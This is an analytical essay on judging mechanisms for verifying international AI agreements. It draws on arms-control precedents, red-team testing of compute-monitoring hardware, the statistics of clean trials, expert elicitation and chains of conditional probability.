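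Simpler methods started much sooner. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and in July and August the two countries carried out more than 150 inspections to check each other's declarations. Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure railcars by hand while they waited for CargoScan.

Soviet officials then raised objections about the storage of CargoScan's tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. In March 1990 they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, and the US secretary of state protested. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the machine was working by the end of the month, 22 months after the treaty explicitly authorising it entered into force.

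This suggests that the assessor of an AI mechanism should estimate both when inspectors could begin using the simplest available method and when the most informative device would be working at a site the prover controls. The second estimate should allow for disputes about procedure, even after both governments have signed. The mechanism should also include a fallback. When inspectors could not use CargoScan to scan a missile, they had the right to take photographs and have its container opened.

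### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Warhead authentication means confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it works. It is the closest precedent for checking AI work without revealing the code and weights.

One approach, the information barrier, uses a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container but shows only whether the object passed. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to pass everything. Any processor that checks AI work raises the same two concerns. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) says that the need to protect sensitive information is usually the main reason verification becomes complicated. It lists three ways to deal with this: improving the barriers, revealing the secret, or designing the measurement so that the equipment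 never collects it.

Alexander Glaser and colleagues took the last route in 2014. Their method has an inspector compare a submitted object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons at it. The host loads the detectors beforehand with a hidden pattern that offsets the readings of a genuine warhead, so a match leaves only a uniform count. The group's calculations indicated that the method could reveal missing material while giving away no information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Such calculations would put the method at a low readiness level on the scale described earlier.

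The United States and Russia worked together on warhead authentication. Pregenzer and Dreicer list it among the projects of an exchange between the two countries that began in 1994 and expired in 2005. Military experts in Russia tested systems for monitoring warheads in storage in 2005 and in transit in 2007. They planned a test of the whole chain for March 2009, but the project ended in December 2008.

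Arms control treaties have mostly worked around the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, these limits gave each side enough transparency without making it feel less secure. NTI's *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements* describes a substantial body of research but still presents it as meeting a future need.

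It is difficult to tell whether verification technology has been too weak for treaties or no treaty has needed it enough. Probably both are true, and each makes the other worse, since governments have little reason to finish a device that no agreement requires. Negotiators of AI agreements may find the problem harder to work around, because counting chips does not show what the chips are doing.

### Iraq and the sites that nobody declared

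Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and checked its accounts of nuclear material. Iraq was meanwhile pursuing a weapon in facilities it had not declared. The extent of the programme became clear only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Baker writes that the country nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Inspectors covered declared sites (subgoals 1.A and 2.A in the terms used for AI) but had little means of searching for undeclared ones (2.B), because the system had not been designed to do so. More frequent visits or more accurate scales at the declared facilities would not have closed this gap. A proposal that only checks AI work inside declared data centers has the same limit, however good its detection rate.

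Governments strengthened the system because of this failure. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for an Additional Protocol. Under this agreement, a state declares more, including some sites that hold no nuclear material, and inspectors can investigate suspicious places much more easily. Inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies. The protocol took six years to write, and it applies only in states that accept it.

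Iran had no such protocol in force in 2002, when an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspections. In these three cases, the decisive information came from a war, an opposition group and defectors. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are a good reason to ask what an AI regime would do with a tip. If inspectors have no right to visit an undeclared building, they may be unable to check a whistleblower's report about it.

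Baker concludes from the reforms that governments can begin with a limited system, provided it includes the authority to close gaps quickly once the political will exists.

### What became of the AI proposals of 2020 and 2021

Two early reports make it possible to check how AI proposals have fared. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended ten ways for developers to support claims about their systems. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed tools for treaties on military AI.

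| Proposal | Position in late 2026 | Still missing for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models (2020) | Leading US firms let a US agency test theirs | Access for a foreign verifier |
| Security features in AI chips (2020) | Nvidia offers Confidential Computing | Resistance to an owner who attacks the machine |
| Precise measurement of compute (2020) | Developers report their own figures | Independent measurement |
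| Hashing of code (2021) | Newer proposals use the technique | A trusted device to compute the hash |
| Monitoring of electromagnetic emissions (2021) | Related experiments use power readings | Tests against a prover who adapts |
| Verification zones in weapons (2021) | No public sign of adoption | Weapons designed to include them |

Hashing turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even a small part of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. Mittelsteadt suggested that an inspector hash a weapon's software after examining it, keep the string and compare it with a new one at the next visit. Hashing was already mathematically sound in 2021, and AI proposals have since adopted it, as in Shavit's fingerprints of model weights. A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but the verifier still needs to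 know that the machine is running that file.

Emissions monitoring uses the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run. A sensor would learn a system's normal pattern of radiation and report any departure from it. Mittelsteadt cites US military-funded research that used a nearly identical method to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. He warns that ageing circuits, nearby power lines and models that change themselves could all disturb the readings. Kimpson's 2026 monitor works on the same principle but measures the current supplied to a chip. Kimpson found that a contaminated reference can hide training, and the same problem applies to emissions monitoring.

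Verification zones would show whether an AI system could fire a weapon. Designers would open the firing controls to inspectors and close off secret parts of the weapon. A checkpoint between the open and closed parts would block commands from the closed parts, so inspectors could trace an order to fire back to a human. The zones would suit the understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. But Mittelsteadt, who proposed them, thought it highly unlikely that existing weapons could easily accommodate them.

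A fourth idea from 2021 was to scramble code so that inspectors could run it without understanding it. This depended on a breakthrough, because the best scrambling methods then available could be cracked in about a day.

The public record doesn't show why each idea advanced or stalled, or whether either report caused what came later. One plausible explanation is that the tools people built were wanted even without a treaty. Cloud customers wanted protected chips, and the US government wanted to know what American models could do. Vela fits this explanation, since the US government needed intelligence on foreign tests with or without a ban. Verification zones and warhead authentication have few uses outside an agreement. An assessor can therefore ask whether anyone would pay for a mechanism if negotiations never started, and expect slower progress if not.

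The products that result may stop at the buyer's needs, however, as Confidential Computing does in leaving out physical attacks by the machine's owner.

### A base rate for development time

A base rate is how often or how quickly something has happened in similar cases. It gives the assessor a starting estimate that doesn't depend on the designers' enthusiasm for their mechanism.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
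|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Agreement, December 1987 | Second test, September 1988 | 9 months |
| CargoScan | Treaty signed, December 1987 | In operation, March 1990 | 27 months |
| Powers to find undeclared sites | Gulf War, 1991 | Model protocol, 1997 | 6 years |
| Seismic identification | Vela begins, 1959 | US goal of 1963 met, late 1960s | 8–10 years |
| Warhead authentication | Joint research, 1994 | No routine treaty use by 2026 | Over 30 years so far |

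The two shortest times leave out earlier research, so they cover only the last stage of development. They suggest that demonstrating and installing a method whose main parts already exist takes one to three years once both governments want it. If the underlying measurement is unproven, a decade is a more sensible starting estimate. The record contains no completion date for a device that must check secrets to the satisfaction of both sides.

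FlexHEG's designers expect deployment in two to four years if integration is straightforward, which is close to the time CargoScan took. But nobody has built FlexHEG's interlock, and the whole device would have to protect secrets from both sides. An assessor should therefore start with an estimate well above four years and lower it only for specific evidence, such as an interlock that has already survived attack.

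The sample supports little more than that. If an assessor counts Vela, the Joint Verification Experiment and the INF equipment as successes and warhead authentication as a failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Even that range assumes a random sample, but historians and laboratories mostly write about projects that mattered.

Selection of this kind can badly distort the success rate. If researchers worked on 20 mechanisms, governments used five, and the published histories cover those five and one other, a reader would see five successes in six, or 83 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent. Nobody has a full list of the verification ideas that laboratories abandoned during the Cold War, so there is no way to correct for this.

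Averaging the times would be a mistake for a similar reason. Warhead authentication has no end date, so the average would leave out the slowest case and make the rest look typical. The assessor should keep it in the table as unfinished and give a range of times for each kind of job. Any estimate shorter than the range needs a checkable reason, such as a working prototype.

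## Getting evidence through prototypes, red teams and expert estimates

A working prototype can justify a shorter time estimate, but how much shorter depends on who has tried to make it fail. Engineers can demonstrate a power meter in their own laboratory within weeks, while a trial on a rival's territory needs two governments to agree and may take years to arrange. An assessor should therefore start with the easiest test that could rule the mechanism out, and move to a harder one only if the design passes.

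### Seven ways to test a mechanism

The table lists seven kinds of test in rough order of cost. The last column describes the false reassurance that a good result on each test can give.

| Test | Question it answers | False comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Paper analysis | Does the design contain a step that cannot work? | The analysts may not have thought of the best attack |
| Simulation | Would the method work if the world behaved like the model? | The simulated cheat knows only the tricks that researchers programmed |
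| Component test | Does this part perform as specified on real hardware? | Nobody attacked it, and the other parts may not fit |
| Integrated prototype | Do the parts work together? | The builders use it the way they intended |
| Independent red team | Can these attackers defeat it with this access, time and money? | A state has more of all three |
| Pilot in a working data center | Does it keep working through real jobs, faults and repairs? | A willing operator has no reason to cheat |
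| Joint trial by rival states | Will each side admit the other's equipment and believe the readings? | Either side may keep its best attack secret |

The order is flexible, because a red team can start before anyone has built anything. Baker and colleagues looked for ways around each mechanism on paper, improved the design and assessed it again, until going further would have taken a substantial research project. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design with questions for specialists throughout, also calls for red-teaming on paper before red-teaming in the lab. Sometimes arithmetic is enough, as when the earlier calculation that a pod of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP using only its internal links ruled out one use of bandwidth limits with almost no effort.

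Component tests produce the first real measurements. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a test meant to prove that an operator has cleared a server's memory and left no half-trained model behind. The operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a seed that the verifier supplies, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. An operator that had kept other data there would have to recalculate the missing numbers. Amodo sets the task so that each missing number takes at least 65,536 calculations, but the server's main processor could do only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply.

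Amodo ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured the speed of the calculations on a server with H200 chips. Scaling up to one server unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system gave an estimate of 43 minutes for the working memory. Including the disks could push the total above 24 hours, because the disk that Amodo tested slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. These estimates help in judging how long the method would take, but they come from tests on smaller hardware that nobody was attacking. Amodo also had to correct its first published results because they left out part of a security requirement, a mistake that timing tests could not have revealed.

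A component can also pass a test that doesn't address the claim a verifier needs to check. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) evaluates four kinds of timed task that indicate how busy a chip is without relying on its firmware. A busy chip could be training a model or serving customers, so a verifier would need other evidence to tell which.

Integrated prototypes are less common. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s.

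A pilot site may be realistic in only some ways. Lucid Computing develops verification technology, and its *Lab Access Program* gives researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. They can learn there how to install a sensor around real cables, access controls and maintenance schedules. But the site has no large cluster of GPUs (chips such as the H100), so a successful pilot there could not show that the sensor recognises a large training run.

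Joint trials come last because they need political agreement. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 showed that rivals can arrange one in under a year when relations are good. But a state that finds a flaw during such a trial may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it later.

### Lucid Computing's European testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that combines an integrated prototype, a red team and a pilot. The company is installing its system in a government-funded research institute, on a cluster that runs the institute's ordinary work. As the developer, the company has an interest in the design's success. Its account contains no results, and none appear to be public yet.

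The first version adds equipment to two H100 servers with eight GPUs each. It will test three claims:

- **Where the chips are.** Each server has an identity tied to its hardware, and auditors check its physical location against that identity.
- **How the operator uses them.** The system compares measurements with a signed list of declared jobs.
- **Which model is loaded.** The protected environments in the processors sign a statement identifying the model.

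The evidence comes from several devices. A small board with a reprogrammable chip starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other parts and signs the power readings. A programmable network card restricts traffic and records measurements of it. A separate computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the Assurance Node, compares all these signals with the declared jobs and issues a receipt linked cryptographically to the previous one. The system never copies or keeps the full traffic, which protects the operator's secrets but would prevent inspectors from checking the raw data to settle a disputed alarm.

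Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the host institute controls the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Both will follow a publication protocol, agreed before testing begins, that includes publishing negative findings. The red team's targets include firmware, signed statements, power readings, network routes and the physical hardware.

This arrangement removes a conflict of interest, since a developer that designs its own test can avoid the parts it expects to fail. The institute also operates the cluster, so its red team can attack from the owner's position, as a cheating state would. But the institute probably has far fewer resources than a state. Baker and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could act as red teams. Their skills would be closer to those of a cheating state, but an agency might want to keep its findings to itself.

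Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and ensuring that each one is properly installed. The testbed reveals nothing about undeclared chips. It can measure and limit leaks through side channels (unintended signals such as timing or heat) but cannot eliminate them.

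The size of the testbed also limits what it can show about the third claim. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of GPU memory, while the weights of the largest frontier models take up several, so a success would apply to smaller models.

Even so, the project would fill a gap. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo that rates recomputation server security, network tap installation, and physical security and audits as not on track, and says that red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

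### Writing a test that could fail

A developer can describe almost any result as encouraging if nobody decided beforehand what would count as failure. The test plan should specify the claim, the attackers' resources and the pass mark before the first trial. The table sets these out for one of Lucid's example claims. Only the claim comes from Lucid's plan; the other entries are illustrative.

| Line | Entry |
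|---|---|
| Claim | "This cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" |
| Violation | A training job that uses at least 2 of the 16 chips for 24 hours |
| Attackers | Six engineers for 12 weeks, with $250,000, the full design, a spare server to take apart and the operator's physical access |
| Honest work | 300 varied inference jobs, including restarts and repairs |
| Pass mark | The system catches the attackers' best method in 30 attempts out of 30, and flags no more than one honest job |

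The pass mark applies to the attackers' best method because a cheat would choose that method, just as it would choose the weakest subgoal. A system that always caught 19 methods but never caught a twentieth should fail, even though its average detection rate would be 95 per cent.

Some of Lucid's published targets meet these rules better than others. The clearest is that estimates of computation from power readings should be within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks. A test could show that a system misses this target, but a system that meets it might still be too inaccurate for a treaty. If the estimates for 100,000 chips were all 10 per cent too low, a prover could hide about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

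Two other targets require the system to detect an unauthorised change of location and network traffic above an approved level. Lucid doesn't say how many attempts the system must catch, so one success might count as a pass. The last target is to repair every serious vulnerability found during the test. A weak red team makes this target easier to meet, and if the team finds nothing, the target is met automatically. The list has no target for identifying the loaded model. The institute's test plan may fill these gaps, and an assessor should look for the plan's numbers when the results come out.

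A repaired mechanism needs a new round of attacks. Repeating the old attack can show only that the developer fixed that particular flaw, and the repair may have introduced another.

When the attackers fail, the report should say "no attack found in 72 person-weeks" and list the access they had, rather than say "secure". *Verification, Feedback, and Learning* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the same point about software in 1970, that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Organisers can learn more from a failed attack by planting some weaknesses without telling the team. If the attackers find only three of ten planted weaknesses, their failure to find any unplanted ones is poor evidence that none exist.

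### What 30 clean trials show

Suppose a mechanism misses a fraction *m* of violations. The chance that it catches every one in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *m* gives approximately

*m* = 3/*n*

After a series of trials with no misses, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty trials without a miss leave a limit of about 10 per cent, and a single miss among them raises it to about 15 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300 trials without a miss.

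Kimpson's chip monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.6 per cent. The rule also works for rates over time. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *T* hours, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*T* an hour.

The trials have to be independent. If a team repeats three set-ups ten times each, and every repeat gives the same result as the first, it effectively has three trials. The exact limit for three clean trials is 63 per cent.

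The rule also assumes that future violations will resemble the trials, but an adversary who adapts will choose violations that don't. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a training run, of which one always works and the rest always fail. Thirty trials with methods chosen at random would have a 97 per cent chance of not including the one that works, and the rule would then put the miss rate below 10 per cent. That is correct for methods chosen at random, where the miss rate is 0.1 per cent, but the rate rises to 100 per cent once a state finds the working method and uses it.

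NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that security evaluations of AI systems must keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and tailor them to each defence. A fixed set of 30 attacks will therefore become less informative as provers learn which attacks it contains.

An assessor can also apply the rule to red-team effort. If attackers find a flaw at a constant average rate, a clean result after *E* person-weeks is compatible with a flaw that takes only *E*/3 person-weeks to find on average. The 72 person-weeks in the example could therefore miss a flaw that takes an average of 24 person-weeks to find, or four weeks for the same six engineers. A state could assign hundreds of people for years, so a clean result gives the assessor only limited reassurance, even before allowing for the state's greater skill.

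### Asking experts

Most parts of a new mechanism will be untested, so the assessor will need expert estimates. For each important component, the assessor should ask someone who builds similar devices and someone who finds ways to defeat them. People who run data centers or have carried out treaty inspections may notice problems that both would miss. For an agreement between two countries, the assessor needs to consult engineers from both, since they may disagree about which suppliers to trust.

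Workshops are now one place to find such people. On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by FAR.AI, one of the two organisers, says the talks covered protected hardware, cryptographic proofs, recomputation, physical sensors and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. The organisers thought proving which version of a model is running looked achievable with current methods. They listed evidence about training, such as how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research, and said many of the approaches were not ready to deploy at scale.

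Expert estimates in this field go out of date quickly, so every one should carry a date. Baker and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a zero-knowledge proof of a model's output took about 500,000 times as much computation as producing the output. A speaker at the 2026 workshop described two years of progress in closing that gap, and the organisers wrote that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

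A question about dates should name the attacker, the conditions and an event that outsiders can observe. Experts asked "When will network taps be ready?" could each imagine a different tap. A better question is "If a government provides $50 million from January 2027, when will a network tap first survive a 12-week attack by an independent team with physical access?" The assessor first asks for the date by which the expert sees a 10 per cent chance of success, then for the 90 per cent date, and finally for the 50 per cent date. Starting with the extremes makes it harder for the expert to pick a favourite date and add a narrow margin around it.

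When an expert's estimate depends on a condition, the assessor separately estimates how likely that condition is. Suppose an expert gives a mechanism a 60 per cent chance of success by 2030 with new funding and 5 per cent without it, and the assessor thinks the funding has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 22 per cent. Scher and Thiergart's estimates are conditional on exceptional political will, so they need the same adjustment.

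Experts should answer alone before they hear one another. They can then exchange reasons and revise their answers. The assessor should keep both sets of answers and record disagreements separately. If four experts estimate that a mechanism will be ready in two, three, three and four years and a fifth says "never", the median is three years, which hides the most important answer. The fifth expert may believe that no inspector could check the chip maker's work. The assessor can then ask the other four about that problem, or look for a test that would settle it.

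### The 18 interviews

Baker and colleagues checked their findings in 18 interviews with experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations who had worked in universities, industry and nonprofits. They adapted the questions to each person, asking which mechanisms were missing, whether they had misjudged any, and what would help prepare for rigorous red-teaming. Such questions are more useful for finding mistakes than a request for a score.

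The interviews are weaker evidence about how likely a mechanism is to work. Baker and colleagues found their experts through professional networks, the papers they had reviewed and recommendations from early interviewees. People who consider the subject hopeless were probably less likely to be interviewed. The interviewers sometimes showed draft figures, which helps experts spot errors but may also lead them to think in the figures' categories. Judging by the published questions, which are lightly condensed, the interviewers did not ask for ranges or dates. The interviews were confidential, so readers cannot match an opinion to a person's experience or interests. The paper is a working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed.

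One question was how likely Nvidia was to have implemented Confidential Computing securely on the H100. The answer depends on whether the expert has in mind a remote hacker or a state with physical access to the server. The TEE.fail attack, published about three months after the paper, required physical access. If the question had specified the attacker, the attack could have confirmed or refuted the experts' answers.

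### Correcting for developers' optimism

Developers know their designs best, so the assessor can ask them what they measured, what failed and which result would make them abandon the design. The assessor can leave estimating the probability of success to people who don't stand to gain from the design.

If the only forecasts available are the developer's, an assessor can adjust them using the developer's track record. Suppose it predicted 12 months for each of three earlier milestones, which actually took 18, 20 and 24. On average, they took 1.7 times as long as predicted, so a new forecast of 18 months becomes about 31. If the developer has no track record, the assessor can use the range from similar projects, such as the one to three years it took to demonstrate and install arms control equipment whose main parts already existed.

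Outsiders are hard to find in such a small field. FAR.AI's account of the workshop lists Amodo, Lucid and RAND as hiring people to build prototypes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists Aaron Scher and Mauricio Baker in its acknowledgements for their comments, and both have led major reviews of verification mechanisms. Such exchanges improve the work, but they also mean that several favourable opinions may rest on the same assumption. An assessor should record each expert's employer, funding and role in the design, and include at least one security specialist who has never worked on AI verification.

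## Turning four judgements into a decision

A mechanism needs all four properties to succeed, and an average can hide the lack of one. Suppose an assessor gives a mechanism 0.9 for technical feasibility, effectiveness and durability, but 0.1 for political feasibility. The average is 0.7. If each score is the probability that the mechanism passes one test, given that it has passed the earlier ones, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. A mechanism with 0.7 on every question would have the same average but a 24 per cent chance of success.

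Real proposals can be this uneven. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI researchers, says its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that the political will does not yet exist and advances in AI would weaken the agreement. Averaging those judgements would give a moderate score to an agreement that states are not ready to sign.

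### A minimum for each question

An assessor can avoid this by setting a minimum for each question. A mechanism that misses one has to be redesigned or rejected, however well it does on the others. For a limit on large training runs, the minimums might be:

- Engineers can install the mechanism at every declared site by January 2029.
- Both governments agree to it, as do the chip makers whose help it needs.
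- It has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a prohibited run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two weeks, and accuses a compliant party less than once in ten years.
- It still meets that standard three years after it starts.

The decision-makers should choose these figures before any results arrive. Otherwise, opponents of an agreement can keep raising the standard. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from the debate over nuclear test bans. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles its seismic signal. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made this method look easiest, then insist that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty.

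Current debates about AI have the same weakness. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down comfortably, and getting no clear answer. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who would decide that a US-China agreement had met its objective, and what would happen if only one side thought it had. Each minimum therefore needs a named person or body to judge whether the mechanism has met it.

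### A chain of conditional probabilities

The assessor then estimates the chance of meeting each minimum, assuming the mechanism has met the earlier ones. The figures here are illustrative.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Engineers build it in time | 0.6 |
| States and firms accept it, if it exists | 0.4 |
| It is effective, in the version they accept | 0.5 |
| It is still effective at the review date | 0.7 |

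The chance of getting through all four steps is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 8 per cent.

Officials may be more willing to accept a device that their own engineers have taken apart than one they have seen only in a drawing. But the version they accept may exempt military sites, which may make it less effective than the version researchers tested.

If each figure could be 0.1 higher or lower, the result could be from 4 to 17 per cent. The extremes are unlikely because all four errors would have to be in the same direction. Even if acceptance, the weakest step, were certain, the result would rise only to 21 per cent.

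### Replacing technology with access, or loosening the rule

Changing the design usually affects several steps. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk around the sites and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

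This needs no new invention, so the chance of having it in time might be 0.95. Inspectors with that much access might have a 0.7 chance of being effective. Their chance of remaining effective might be 0.8, since people can adapt to new training methods. But they would see most of a company's secrets. If the chance of acceptance is only 0.1, multiplying the four gives about 5 per cent, below the 8 per cent for the device.

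AI Frontiers argues that inspections would expose little that rivals could not get anyway, because employees change jobs and spies can already steal research. That is plausible for a company's ideas, but less so for government work on the same chips. Its argument that political will could appear suddenly is stronger. If an AI accident raised the chance of acceptance to 40 per cent for inspection and 70 per cent for the device, inspection would have a 21 per cent chance of success and the device 15 per cent. The better choice depends on the politics, so the assessor should report the chances both with and without such a shift.

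Loosening the rule can also help. Daley's agreement, for example, requires countries to declare their largest training runs but does not cap them. If a looser rule like this raised acceptance of the device from 0.4 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, the chain would give 13 per cent. But the parties would gain less from the agreement, because warning of a dangerous model does not stop anyone from building it.

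Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, would instead limit agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. States might accept such rules more readily because they would give up few beneficial uses. But narrow rules aren't always easier to agree on. Harack and colleagues think detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, faces severe political challenges.

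### How the questions pull against each other

Because of the transparency-security tradeoff, more access tends to make a mechanism more effective but less acceptable. The table varies the access for the device in the first chain and holds the other two steps at 0.6 and 0.7.

| What the verifier gets | Accepted | Effective | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6% |
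| Power readings and filtered records | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Full records and site visits | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3% |

The middle option does best with these figures. All four ratings must describe the same version of the mechanism. An assessor who combined the acceptability of power readings with the effectiveness of full records would get 24 per cent, but none of the options has both.

Simplicity involves a similar trade-off. A rival's engineers can examine a power meter fairly easily, but they can learn little from its readings about what the chips are calculating. A device that analyses all the chips' traffic provides much better evidence, but has more hardware and software in which someone could hide a backdoor.

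Verification can also conflict with protection against theft. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a set of policy recommendations published by the think tank Institute for Progress in August 2026, proposes one data center designed for verification and another to protect model weights from the most capable states. The two are separate because some verification equipment could give attackers and disloyal employees more ways in.

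### What the mechanism adds to a regime

A mechanism's value depends on what the regime can already detect. Suppose a regime has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating on subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding an undeclared cluster (2.B). Adding a device that catches 95 per cent of false workload records would make no difference to a prover that planned to build a secret site. A search programme that found only 30 per cent of secret sites, independently of the existing search, would raise the chance of finding such a site, and so the detection rate of the whole regime, from 10 to 37 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

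The duplicate may become useful later as a backup. Suppose the regime has added the search programme, and its existing check on 1.A has a one-in-five chance of failing completely. Without the duplicate, that failure would reduce the regime's detection rate from 37 per cent to zero. The duplicate would prevent this if it did not fail for the same reason, so it would raise the average detection rate by about 7 percentage points.

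This way of judging mechanisms currently favours some low-tech ones. Baker and colleagues think provers will probably be able to get around chip features, network taps and sensors until research on these mechanisms has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Their effectiveness is unclear, but they would add to a regime that has almost no other means of verification.

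The Institute for Progress also wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign compute. This would help the US with subgoal 2.B, but it would help a joint regime less because other countries could not easily check the findings.

### Four decisions, four standards

An 8 per cent chance of success can justify funding research, but it is far too low to rely on for national security. The assessor should therefore ask which decision the assessment is for. The standards in the table are suggestions.

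| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | The grant and the researchers' time | The possible gain justifies the cost |
| Run a pilot | Equipment, disruption and perhaps some secrets | The parts work separately, and analysts know of no cheap attack |
| Write it into an agreement | A duty that nobody can carry out, or a dispute | A prototype works, everyone who must consent has done so, and a fallback exists |
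| Rely on it for security | A rival finishes a prohibited model unnoticed | It meets every minimum under attack by state-level teams, and an independent layer backs it up |

Whether research is worth funding depends partly on how its cost compares with its expected benefit. Suppose a $10 million project would raise the chance of building the device in time from 0.6 to 0.75. The probability of the whole chain would rise from 8.4 to 10.5 per cent, a gain of 2.1 percentage points. The project would be worth its cost if a working mechanism were worth more than about $480 million.

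Negotiators can include a mechanism in an agreement before it is ready if the duty to use it begins only when it passes a specified test. Until then, the parties could use a simpler method, as the inspectors at Votkinsk did when they measured railcars by hand. Daley adds that the parties should agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

By the time a government decides whether to rely on the device, engineers have built it and states have accepted it. Only the last two steps remain uncertain, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent. That is four times the original figure, but a government that stopped its own AI programme on this basis would probably not get the protection it was counting on.

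### Choosing the next study

The most useful study is one whose result could change the decision. Suppose an agency will pay for a pilot only if the chain reaches 12 per cent, it can afford one study first, and good and bad results are equally likely.

| Study | Probability it would revise | Chain after good news | Chain after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Built in time, to 0.8 or 0.4 | 11% | 6% |
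| Talks with officials | Accepted, to 0.7 or 0.1 | 15% | 2% |
| Red team | Effective, to 0.8 or 0.2 | 13% | 3% |
| Forecast of algorithmic progress | Still effective, to 0.9 or 0.5 | 11% | 6% |

The agency could learn something from both the component test and the forecast, but neither could raise the chain to 12 per cent. The agency should choose between the talks and the red team, perhaps on cost and speed.

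The Institute for Progress applies similar reasoning to prizes. Early evidence suggests that identifying AI work from readings such as power and temperature may be trivial when nobody disguises it, so the institute wants prizes to reward methods that still work when someone tries to disguise it. It also recommends reviewing designs on paper before attacking real equipment, because a practical exercise would probably not reveal that a state could blackmail an employee.

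### Funding research before anyone knows it will work

The Institute for Progress recommends public support for a field it calls "still in its infancy", with barely 50 people working in it even on an optimistic count. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, co-led by CAISI, the US agency that tests advanced models. The consortium would provide shared hardware, offer prizes and coordinate a pilot data center that intelligence agencies would try to defeat. It could also hold a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win money by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

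The institute also wants two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to run their own programmes, since the urgency justifies several attempts at once. Parallel programmes improve only the chance of getting a design that is ready in time and effective. In the first example, one design has a 0.3 chance of being both, so three independent designs would have a 66 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But all three would need the same governments' consent and face the same advances in AI. If the probabilities for those two steps stay at 0.4 and 0.7, the overall chance rises from 8 to 18 per cent, and no number of designs could raise it above 28 per cent.

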